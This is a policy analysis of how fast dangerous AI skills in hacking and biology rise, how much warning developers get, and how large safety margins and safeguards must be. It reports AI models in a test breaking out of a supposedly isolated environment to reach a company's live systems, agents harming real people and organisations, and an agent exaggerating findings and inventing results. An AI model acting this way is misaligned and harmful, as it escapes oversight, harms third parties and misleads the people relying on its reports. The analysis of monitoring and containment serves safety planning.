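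*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted this. If hacking skill rose the same way, there would be no early sign to trigger an if-then plan.

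Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of these jumps. Suppose a test gives credit only if all five digits of an answer are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time will score about 3%, a model at 80% per digit will score 33%, and one at 95% will score 77%. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came, the improvement was smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

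Small tests make this worse. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts scores zero on a 100-question test nine times out of ten, so it looks the same as a model that never succeeds.

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on several tests models did no better than guessing until their overall error in predicting text fell below a certain level. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that models assigned more probability to the right answers before their scores began to rise, so the dispute is partly about which measurement matters.

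For many dangerous skills, the measurement that matters gives no partial credit. An intruder stuck at step 31 of 32 has not taken over the network. The danger can therefore jump even if the underlying skill rose smoothly. The work by Schaeffer and colleagues is another reason to track partial scores, such as the average number of steps completed, as well as completed attacks.

### Predicting a jump before training the model

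In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) let small models attempt each problem until one answer worked, which let them measure even success rates far below 1%. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they used the trend across the small models to predict its score on a programming test almost exactly.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the task they wanted to forecast. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a lower level of general capability than models given only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data lowers that level further. By extrapolating from this shift, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability.

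Anthropic's first policy required new tests at the same fourfold step, so a forecast of this kind could in principle cover one testing interval. But the researchers tried these methods on general-knowledge questions, word problems and short programs, and a model's success at a long attack on a network is much harder to predict. The developer would also have to know how much effective compute separates the next model from the present one, which is hard to estimate when much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning.

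### The record of past forecasts

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 skilled forecasters. Most of the experts thought no AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and found that it already matched such a team.

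The date depends on which team the model has to match. The comparison with expert teams in the biology section would put the match in 2026, which still leaves the experts' forecast off by more than three years. The test was also new, so many of these experts probably did not know how well existing models did on it, and part of their error may have come from misjudging those models.

The panel's median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models reached such capabilities. By the experts' estimates, a change that multiplied the risk by five arrived years before most of them expected it.

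AISI's forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range failed faster. Both Astra models solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," in a post quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, so the forecast was wrong by at least four months, or a little under one doubling at AISI's February rate. The error could be much larger, because we don't know when AISI expected a model to solve the range.

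cursdeguvernare.ro reports that cyber progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept revising them upwards, a pattern more worrying than this single miss. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should be about as likely to revise down as up. Several revisions in the same direction suggest that each one was too small, and that the next forecast should go further than the latest data alone seem to justify. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said there is "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber will slow, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will continue.

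Some forecasts have been too high. When Active Site planned its laboratory trial, it assumed that far more novices would complete the core tasks than did, both with and without models, so it misjudged both how hard the work was and how much models would help. Forecasts that miss badly also get more attention than those that are about right. Still, the known misses suggest that people have tended to underestimate how fast test scores rise, and may overestimate how soon models with higher scores change what novices can do in a laboratory.

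### The warning-time formula on AISI's data

AISI's cyber horizons make it possible to check the formula against something that has already happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Suppose an analyst had asked then how long it would take for a model to reach 8 hours. Both figures assume the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the under-elicitation factor drops out. So does the detection delay, because the question is when the skill arrives and not when anyone hears of it. That leaves

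**time to arrival = D × log₂(H / h)**

A rise from 16 minutes to 8 hours is a factor of 30, or 4.9 doublings. It should have taken 39 months at AISI's November 2025 rate of 8 months per doubling, or 23 months at the February 2026 rate of 4.7 months. In May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt.

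Six tasks are too few to establish the horizon's doubling time precisely, though it is about 1.6 months if the results are taken at face value. If each task is an independent trial, a model that solves tasks of this length only 61% of the time would still have a 5% chance of solving all six. With a β of 0.86, as in the earlier examples, that model's 80% horizon would be about 2.7 hours instead of 8.

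Sonnet 4.5 may also not have been the best model available in September 2025. The table shows the results if the best model was actually at 32 minutes, if Mythos Preview reached only 2.7 hours, or if both were true.

| Rise in the 80% horizon | Doublings | Predicted time at the November rate | Predicted time at the February rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes to 8 hours | 4.9 | 39 months | 23 months |
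| 32 minutes to 8 hours | 3.9 | 31 months | 18 months |
| 16 minutes to 2.7 hours | 3.3 | 27 months | 16 months |
| 32 minutes to 2.7 hours | 2.3 | 19 months | 11 months |

Every prediction is longer than the actual time. Even in the bottom row, the November rate gives more than twice the actual time, while the February rate comes fairly close. A doubling time of 3 months, the fast case suggested earlier for cyber, gives about 15 months in the top row and 7 in the bottom row, a range that includes the actual time.

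The test is somewhat unfair to the February estimate, because an analyst in February would have started from a newer and better model than Sonnet 4.5. AISI also warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. The surprise was much smaller on software tasks. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its calculation from METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4 months, though METR's tasks were also too short to measure that model well.

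The formula failed here because of the rate used in it. An analyst who used only the official central estimate would have expected the skill between August 2027 and the end of 2028, and a safeguard timed to that estimate would have been at least 15 months late. Calculating a fast case as well would have helped.

### How large a safety margin has to be

If forecasts of the arrival date are this unreliable, a developer can instead set its trigger so far below the dangerous level that the skill cannot cover the distance before the next test. The margin has to allow for growth between tests, for the time it takes to get a result, and for anything the test failed to bring out:

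**M = U × 2^((T + L) / D)**

M, the safety margin, is the dangerous horizon divided by the horizon that triggers action. T is the time between tests. As before, U is the under-elicitation factor, L is the detection delay and D is the doubling time.

If the horizon doubles every 4 months and is tested every 6 months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests. If better elicitation would add another factor of 2, the margin has to be 5.7-fold, so the trigger for a dangerous horizon of 16 hours would be about 2 hours 50 minutes. This assumes that test results are immediate. If they take a month, the margin has to be 6.7-fold.

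The table gives the margin for an under-elicitation factor of 2 and no delay.

| Time between tests | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 6 months | 16 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 months | 128 | 16 | 5.7 |

If progress becomes twice as fast, a developer has to test twice as often to keep the same margin. But frequent testing cannot make up for weak tests. AISI's larger token budget implies a further factor of 7. Including it, six-monthly tests at a 4-month doubling time need a margin of a factor of almost 20, which lowers the trigger for a 16-hour danger to about 48 minutes. Even with daily tests, the trigger could be no higher than 2 hours 20 minutes.

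The arithmetic also assumes steady growth. On the rough estimate in the cyber section, GPT-6 Astra was about three doublings, or eightfold, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer with a 5.7-fold margin could have tested Sol, found it just below the trigger, and then passed the dangerous level with its next release. Weekly testing would have helped only if it included checkpoints, because there was no finished model between the two. The margin should therefore cover at least the largest jump between two generations so far, even if the average rate suggests a smaller margin.

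A large margin triggers expensive safeguards for skills that may still be far from dangerous, and some of those safeguards will look unnecessary in hindsight. Developers have an interest in keeping the margin small, which is a good reason to put the margin in writing before the results come in.

### Testing triggers in company policies and law

Anthropic's first policy set a three-month testing interval. In October 2024, the company changed this to six months' worth of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other methods. Under the February 2026 rewrite, which moved away from fixed compute steps, Anthropic is to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

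OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, sets no compute threshold for testing. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents for internal use that substantially advance the state of the art, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model.

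Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) originally aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version calls for testing "regularly". It also defines an alert threshold, a score that signals a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as amounts of compute or stages of development. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace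 it within a month.

| Rules | Earlier trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, and every 3 months | Risk report every 3 to 6 months |
| OpenAI | Twofold effective compute | New frontier models, major internal agents, significant changes in use |
| Google DeepMind | Sixfold effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning | "Regularly", with an alert threshold |
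| EU Code of Practice | No earlier EU rule | Before release, at chosen trigger points, and an update every 6 months |

All three companies dropped their numerical compute steps. That is defensible, because compute has become a poor guide to when skills rise. R1-Zero's mathematics score rose fivefold in a run that used less than 4% as much compute as pre-training. A trigger based on raw compute would have missed that rise. A trigger based on effective compute would catch such a run only if the developer already knew how much the new training method added to effective compute.

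But the replacements leave more to the developers' judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat unless the company explains the change. They also scored companies in four areas. Even a company that matched the best score on every criterion for risk analysis and evaluation would reach only 39% in that area, the lowest such figure of the four.

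Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest of these rules to the arithmetic above, because it depends on what could happen before the next test. The framework allows for more frequent tests or a lower threshold if progress speeds up. But it gives no figure for the interval or the buffer, so outsiders cannot check whether the buffer is large enough.

A six-month limit between tests is long given the pace of progress in 2026. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows 3.2-fold in six months, and at half that doubling time it grows tenfold. Developers release models more often than twice a year, so in practice the tests before each release detect most of the rise in capabilities. The six-month rule mainly detects gains from new scaffolds and larger budgets in models already in use.

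### Tests during training and before internal use

A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any harm the model could do inside the company before then. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify. This requirement does not set how often they must test.

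OpenAI blocked internal use of GPT-6 Astra until the model passed an alignment evaluation, which looks for signs that a model will act against the intentions of its users or developer. A model can pass such an evaluation and still be extremely good at hacking.

OpenAI also tested Astra's cyber skills before release. In August 2026, it said that preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. A model can also reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. The public therefore had about four weeks' notice that such a model might be coming, instead of the two days it would have had if OpenAI had waited for the final rating.

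Earlier tests on checkpoints would give a developer more time, but a full set of tests every few days would be slow and expensive. A practical compromise is to run a small automated set throughout training and bring in experts when its scores change. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops testing where results are already precise or stable, which should make frequent testing cheaper. Brief fine-tuning before each test would help with checkpoints that perform badly only because they do not yet follow instructions.

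### AISI's testing pause in August and September 2026

Outside tests can also be interrupted. In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. It had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out what a capable attacker could do with the models. During the test, agents took action against real people and organisations, which led AISI to pause its riskiest cyber tests until around 1 October.

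In two months, a horizon would grow by about a third at AISI's February rate, or by about 60% on the steeper trend it measured with 50 million tokens. The timing was also unlucky, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause. AISI still did some work on the model, and on 28 September it published a study of Astra's behaviour in simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software the targets rely on.

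The pause may have delayed the Zero Energy result by only a few weeks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates the institute's harder ranges to the months after April. Five months of building would mean the Zero Energy range was finished in September at the earliest. Its software also lacked updates from September onwards, which suggests that AISI finished it around then.

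Limited access to models may have caused a second gap. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, reports in September claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* presents the wider block on new models as fact, but British ministers have never confirmed it. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

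Such gaps may become more common as models improve. A realistic cyber test needs a capable model with its filters off and often an internet connection. A more capable model can do more damage if it escapes the test, so testers need stronger isolation, which takes time to build. An analyst who relies on outside tests should add these gaps to the detection delay. In the earlier example, a two-month gap on top of the four-month delay would cut the warning from 8 months to 6.

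## Whether the warning is long enough to build safeguards

In 2025 and 2026, developers treated several models as having reached a dangerous level of skill. The dates of those decisions show that developers mostly had between three and seven months of warning. They had their own safeguards ready for each public release, partly because they had begun the work before the first public sign of that skill. Safeguards that depend on governments, DNA suppliers and everyone who runs software take much longer.

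### Four cases from first sign to safeguard

For each case, the table lists the date of the first public sign that a threshold was near, then the date the developer began to treat the threshold as reached, and then the date it released a protected model to the public.

| Case | First public sign | Threshold treated as reached | Protected public release | Sign to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 3 months |
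| OpenAI, biology | 25 February 2025, deep research | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI, cyber | 5 February 2026, first model treated as High | 7 August 2026 (Critical not ruled out), 1 September (confirmed) | 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra | 7 months |
| Anthropic, cyber | April 2026, Mythos Preview | April 2026, access restricted | June 2026, Fable 5 | 2 months |

A company can delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready, so the times in the last column depend on any such delay as well as on how fast the skill rose.

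Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons to need no new protections. But it had improved somewhat on related tasks, and Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to protect its next top model more strongly, whether or not tests had shown a need. Anthropic announced the new protections on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

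AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combines measures against misuse with more than 100 security controls that protect the model weights. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less and was not near the threshold. Two models of the same generation can therefore need different protection.

OpenAI's first warning sign is harder to date. Deep research, a web-browsing model, ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rated it a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's rules at the time barred the release of any model whose risk was above medium after safeguards. In April, OpenAI judged that o3 itself was below the High level, though it described its models as on the cusp of helping novices.

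The most explicit warning came on 18 June 2025, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some of o3's successors to reach High, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology and chemistry, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). A medium rating alone is a weak sign, so the three months from o3 to ChatGPT agent are probably a fairer estimate of the warning time than the five months in the table.

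ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family as o3. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes it as combining deep research with Operator, an earlier product that controls a web browser, and adding a command line. A developer that had timed its safeguards to the next base model would have had them ready too late for ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability on 5 February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Six months later, a few days of tests on Astra gave such strong results that the company could not rule out the Critical level. It reached that conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). By Astra's release on 3 September, the public had had seven months' notice that cyber skills were becoming dangerous, but only 27 days' notice that Astra might be Critical.

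Anthropic's cyber case had the least warning, because the company had to hold back the same model whose capabilities caused the alarm. A developer can restrict access quickly, then build other safeguards while the restriction is in place.

A government can restrict access quickly too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access. Withdrawing a closed model is one of the few safeguards that work within days, but it also takes the model away from defenders.

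### How much of the work began before the sign

The if-then plan assumes that a developer can wait for the first sign of a dangerous capability and then build the missing safeguards. To check whether that would have worked, we need to know when work on each safeguard began. We have the clearest dates for Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters central to ASL-3's protection against misuse.

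Anthropic ran a first programme in 2024 that rewarded outside researchers for finding jailbreaks. In January 2025 it published its research on the classifiers, which described thousands of hours of attempted attacks on them. It deployed the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 that May. Going from early testing to deployment therefore took at least nearly five months, and Anthropic must have started the research before the tests.

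The first public sign came only three months before deployment. The time by which a developer has to start before the sign is

**Head start needed = safeguard lead time − warning time**

Anthropic needed at least five months to prepare the classifiers but had only three months' warning, so it had to start at least two months before the warning came. If it had waited for the results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it would have had to delay Opus 4 or release it without the classifiers. Its policy had promised in September 2023, 20 months before ASL-3 took effect, to protect level 3 models more strongly. Anthropic did not work on the classifiers for all of that time, but the early promise gave it a reason to start well before any model needed them.

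Anthropic explains its decision in much the same way. It says that acting early let it develop, test and refine the protections before it needed them, and that it could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent were also partly in place before the warning sign. By February 2025, OpenAI was using output classifiers, blocklists and abuse monitoring for deep research. In June, it described how it was strengthening its biology safeguards and adding security controls. These dates don't show when the biology work began.

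Astra's cyber safeguards had a clearer head start because OpenAI had strengthened its protections with each launch since February 2026. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that look for signs of abuse in the model's internal activity. It then trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, which is why OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account checks. The 27 days between the August warning and the release were enough time to improve this system, but would have been far too little to build it.

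The three cases with usable dates therefore show that a developer can finish a major safeguard between the warning sign and the release if it has already started building it, but not that it can build one from scratch in that time.

Safeguards also need repairs after deployment. Anthropic expected its first version of ASL-3 to be imperfect, and outside testers had already found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. The company aims to reinforce its classifiers against new jailbreaks within days to weeks. That is short compared with any of the warnings in the table, but a developer can only make these repairs to a model it still controls.

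### Dangers that arrive before release

The dates in the table are mostly about protecting the public from a released model. The warning is much shorter for harm a model does while the developer is still training or testing it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its most capable models on hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards, in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

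OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards its public products had at the time would have prevented the incident. Suitable safeguards therefore existed, but they were not fully in force where the models were running. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the human decisions to reduce the safeguards and to rely on an environment that was not properly sealed. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how people run them.

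After the attack, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It kept larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August, more than six weeks after the attack. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

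On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, so that it could interrupt risky actions. People inside the company had evidently been doing some work with Astra without controls that OpenAI now considered necessary. The August result gave no usable warning for that work because the model already existed.

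OpenAI had six months to prepare for this after the High rating in February. It could have put the stricter controls in place before training a model that might need them. That would have slowed research on models that turned out to be less capable, but a developer cannot tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous model.

OpenAI's repairs seem to have helped. In a test based on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But this is OpenAI's own test of a failure it already knew about, so a model could pass it and still misbehave in a way that nobody had thought to test.

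When a developer controls the danger, it can make up for a missing warning by pausing. OpenAI could stop training until the new controls were ready, which meant a few weeks of delay. It could not give a hospital or power company more time to protect its network in the same way.

### Safeguards that take longer

The lead times below come from cases where the length of the work can be estimated at least roughly. They are not all measured from the same starting point, so small differences between them mean little.

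| Safeguard | Who has to act | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing a classifier against a new jailbreak | Developer | Days to weeks |
| Stronger isolation and monitoring for training | Developer | 2 to 7 weeks at OpenAI in 2026 |
| New classifiers against biological misuse | Developer | At least 5 months at Anthropic |
| National rules for screening DNA orders | Government, suppliers and buyers | 18 months planned in the US, before a rewrite |
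| Protecting weights against leading states | Developer, probably with government help | Several years |
| Patching one known flaw | Every organisation that uses the software | Hours, if it follows the NCSC's advice |

ASL-3 security is meant to stop attackers who don't work for a state. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, of which the third should stop criminal groups and insiders, the fourth should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth should stop even their highest-priority operations. RAND concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over the coming years. A developer that started this work at the first sign of a dangerous skill would finish long after its models had acquired that skill.

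Partial measures can still slow a theft. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. The weights are such large files that copying them would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice. At a hypothetical limit of 1 megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. Anthropic describes its own limits as preliminary and does not yet claim this level of protection.

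Rules for DNA screening depend on politics as well as engineering. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for a framework requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The White House published the framework in April 2024, and the requirement was due to start a year later. In May 2025, eighteen months after the first order, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, which made the rules uncertain again. Individual suppliers can start screening before the rules require it, but a customer whom one supplier turns away may go to another that doesn't screen.

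Patching one flaw takes much less time, but attackers are getting faster. In May 2025, the NCSC reported that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in attacks had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. By December 2026, the agency was telling organisations to fix flaws within hours. Some can't because their systems are too old to patch or monitor. According to Help Net Security, the NCSC advises them to replace such systems or take them offline if they face the internet, and until then to assume that someone may already have broken in.

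Replacing those systems takes longer than installing a patch, especially in critical industries. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the energy sector still relies on many old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet. An electricity company can't necessarily shut one down for a few weeks while it installs something safer. The NCSC doesn't say how long replacement will take, but at many organisations it will determine how soon safeguards are in place, however quickly they install routine patches.

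### The adaptation buffer and open-weight models

When a dangerous skill first appears, only one or two developers have it, and they can monitor who uses their models. Then other developers catch up, and someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time between the first appearance and wide availability the adaptation buffer. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, she argues that governments can't expect to stop the spread permanently and should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

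AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates the buffer in cyber. AISI tested GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack described earlier, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

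AISI considers the longer, seven-month lag on simulated networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. But those tests are closer to a real attack, so the result shouldn't be dismissed. The models' own safeguards added almost no extra time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the study, occasionally refused a task, but complied after AISI asked again a few times.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. An attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Claude attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's model. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes complete every step, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

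When AISI published these results, it couldn't say whether open-weight models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, AISI and its US counterpart got a partial answer by testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so.

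One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. The gap was wider in exploiting recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running its own code, in any of 41 cases, while the best closed models did in about 20.

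The Kimi K3 results suggest that restricting access to Mythos Preview gained some time, perhaps a few months on ordinary network attacks and longer on difficult exploits. A month earlier, in June, Uren (2026) had written in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had already closed the gap, which would mean the restriction gained no time.

By December, the NCSC expected open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's to arrive during 2027, Help Net Security reports. If they trail by AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, they would match GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, between early January and early April. AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December, nearly three months after the release, which left defenders one to four months. OpenAI's Critical rating had been public since the start of September, but a company's rating gives defenders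 less to act on than the government's own test.

Defenders outside the developers can use the buffer as well as the warning before it, provided that the safeguards on the closed model hold:

**Time for outside defenders = warning time + open-weight lag**

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings were seven months apart. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, a defender who acted on the High rating in February 2026 had 11 to 14 months before those models might match Astra, while one who waited for the December test had 1 to 4 months.

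A state that steals the weights doesn't have to catch up, so the buffer disappears. AISI also cautions that its estimate of 4 to 7 months applies only to cyber. In biology, an open-weight model could be closer to the frontier or further behind.

### The case that precaution and slow diffusion are enough

One reason for optimism is that companies have taken precautions before confirming they were needed. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 before it had shown that the model needed them, and OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra before confirming the Critical rating. In biology, both companies had stronger safeguards in force when they released their first models at the higher level. Anthropic accepted a moderate burden of extra computing and wrongly blocked requests, and it could reverse its decision if the safeguards proved unnecessary.

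The dates support this argument for safeguards that the developer controls. Three months' warning can be enough if a company starts early enough. But the record does not show how well the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. If it couldn't, the absence of a disaster is little evidence that the classifiers work.

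In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that new AI skills take a long time to change the world. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products. Adoption depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, which they expect to take decades in many fields. On this view, a test result is an early warning even if the skill already exists, because widespread harm is still a long way off.

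According to ITPro's summary of the NCSC's annual review, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks during the year, 80 of them nationally significant. The review also found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began through flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or weaknesses in remote services. Attackers were still succeeding with these old methods, most of which defenders already know how to block.

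The review covers only the year up to 31 August 2026, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra three days later. The review shows how slowly earlier models changed real attacks, which is useful but indirect evidence about the newest models.

Attackers may also adopt new tools faster than the organisations that Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have in mind, because criminals don't need approval from a regulator or a purchasing department. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Skilled attackers were evidently using a commercial model on a large scale well before Mythos Preview.

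Only a few of the intrusions in the same campaign succeeded, and the attackers had to spend time checking the agent's work because it exaggerated its findings and invented some results. Better models will probably need less checking, so this obstacle may not last as long as the ones that slow down a hospital or a bank.

In late November 2026, an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions cut off millions of benefit claimants from many of its online services. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* describes the attack as AI-assisted and reports that claimants still had no access on the fifth day. The government had not said who was responsible. Without knowing which model the attackers used and what it did for them, nobody can tell whether they could have done the same damage without AI. If AI was essential, the attack would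 be evidence that harm can follow new AI capabilities within months.

### The case that the warning is too short

The case that the warning is too short rests on comparing it with the time safeguards take to build. Seven months, the longest interval in the table of cases, would be enough for new classifiers or better isolation during training, but not for national DNA screening rules that take 18 months, or for protecting weights against leading states. It was easy for Anthropic to start on classifiers two months early, but if a sign gave three months' warning, a government would need to have started work on an 18-month rule 15 months before the sign appeared.

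In biology, for example, if a government had ordered DNA screening rules when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and the work had taken 18 months, the rules would have started in August 2026, 15 months after Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help. Until then, protection had to come from either the developers' classifiers or the difficulty of laboratory work. In Active Site's trial, mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, which suggests that the difficulty of the work protected people for at least part of those 15 months. The trial is much weaker evidence about the second half of that period, when the models were newer.

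Slow diffusion matters most to the if-then plan here because it lengthens the warning. If a skilled model takes two years to make a real difference to people who want to build weapons, there is enough time after the first sign in a written test to put in place a rule that takes 18 months, but if it takes three months, the rule will be at least a year late. Nobody has measured this interval for biology, so a government that waits for that sign is relying on an estimate it cannot check.

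Slow diffusion is less reassuring when the risk is stolen weights. A leading state already employs people who can run a large model and use it in attacks, so it doesn't have to wait for a commercial product. The 2025 campaign shows that at least one state-sponsored group was willing to use a model in attacks even when it could reach the model only through a company's service. Seven months' warning does little for a developer that needs years to secure its weights, unless it is willing to limit what it trains until they are secure.

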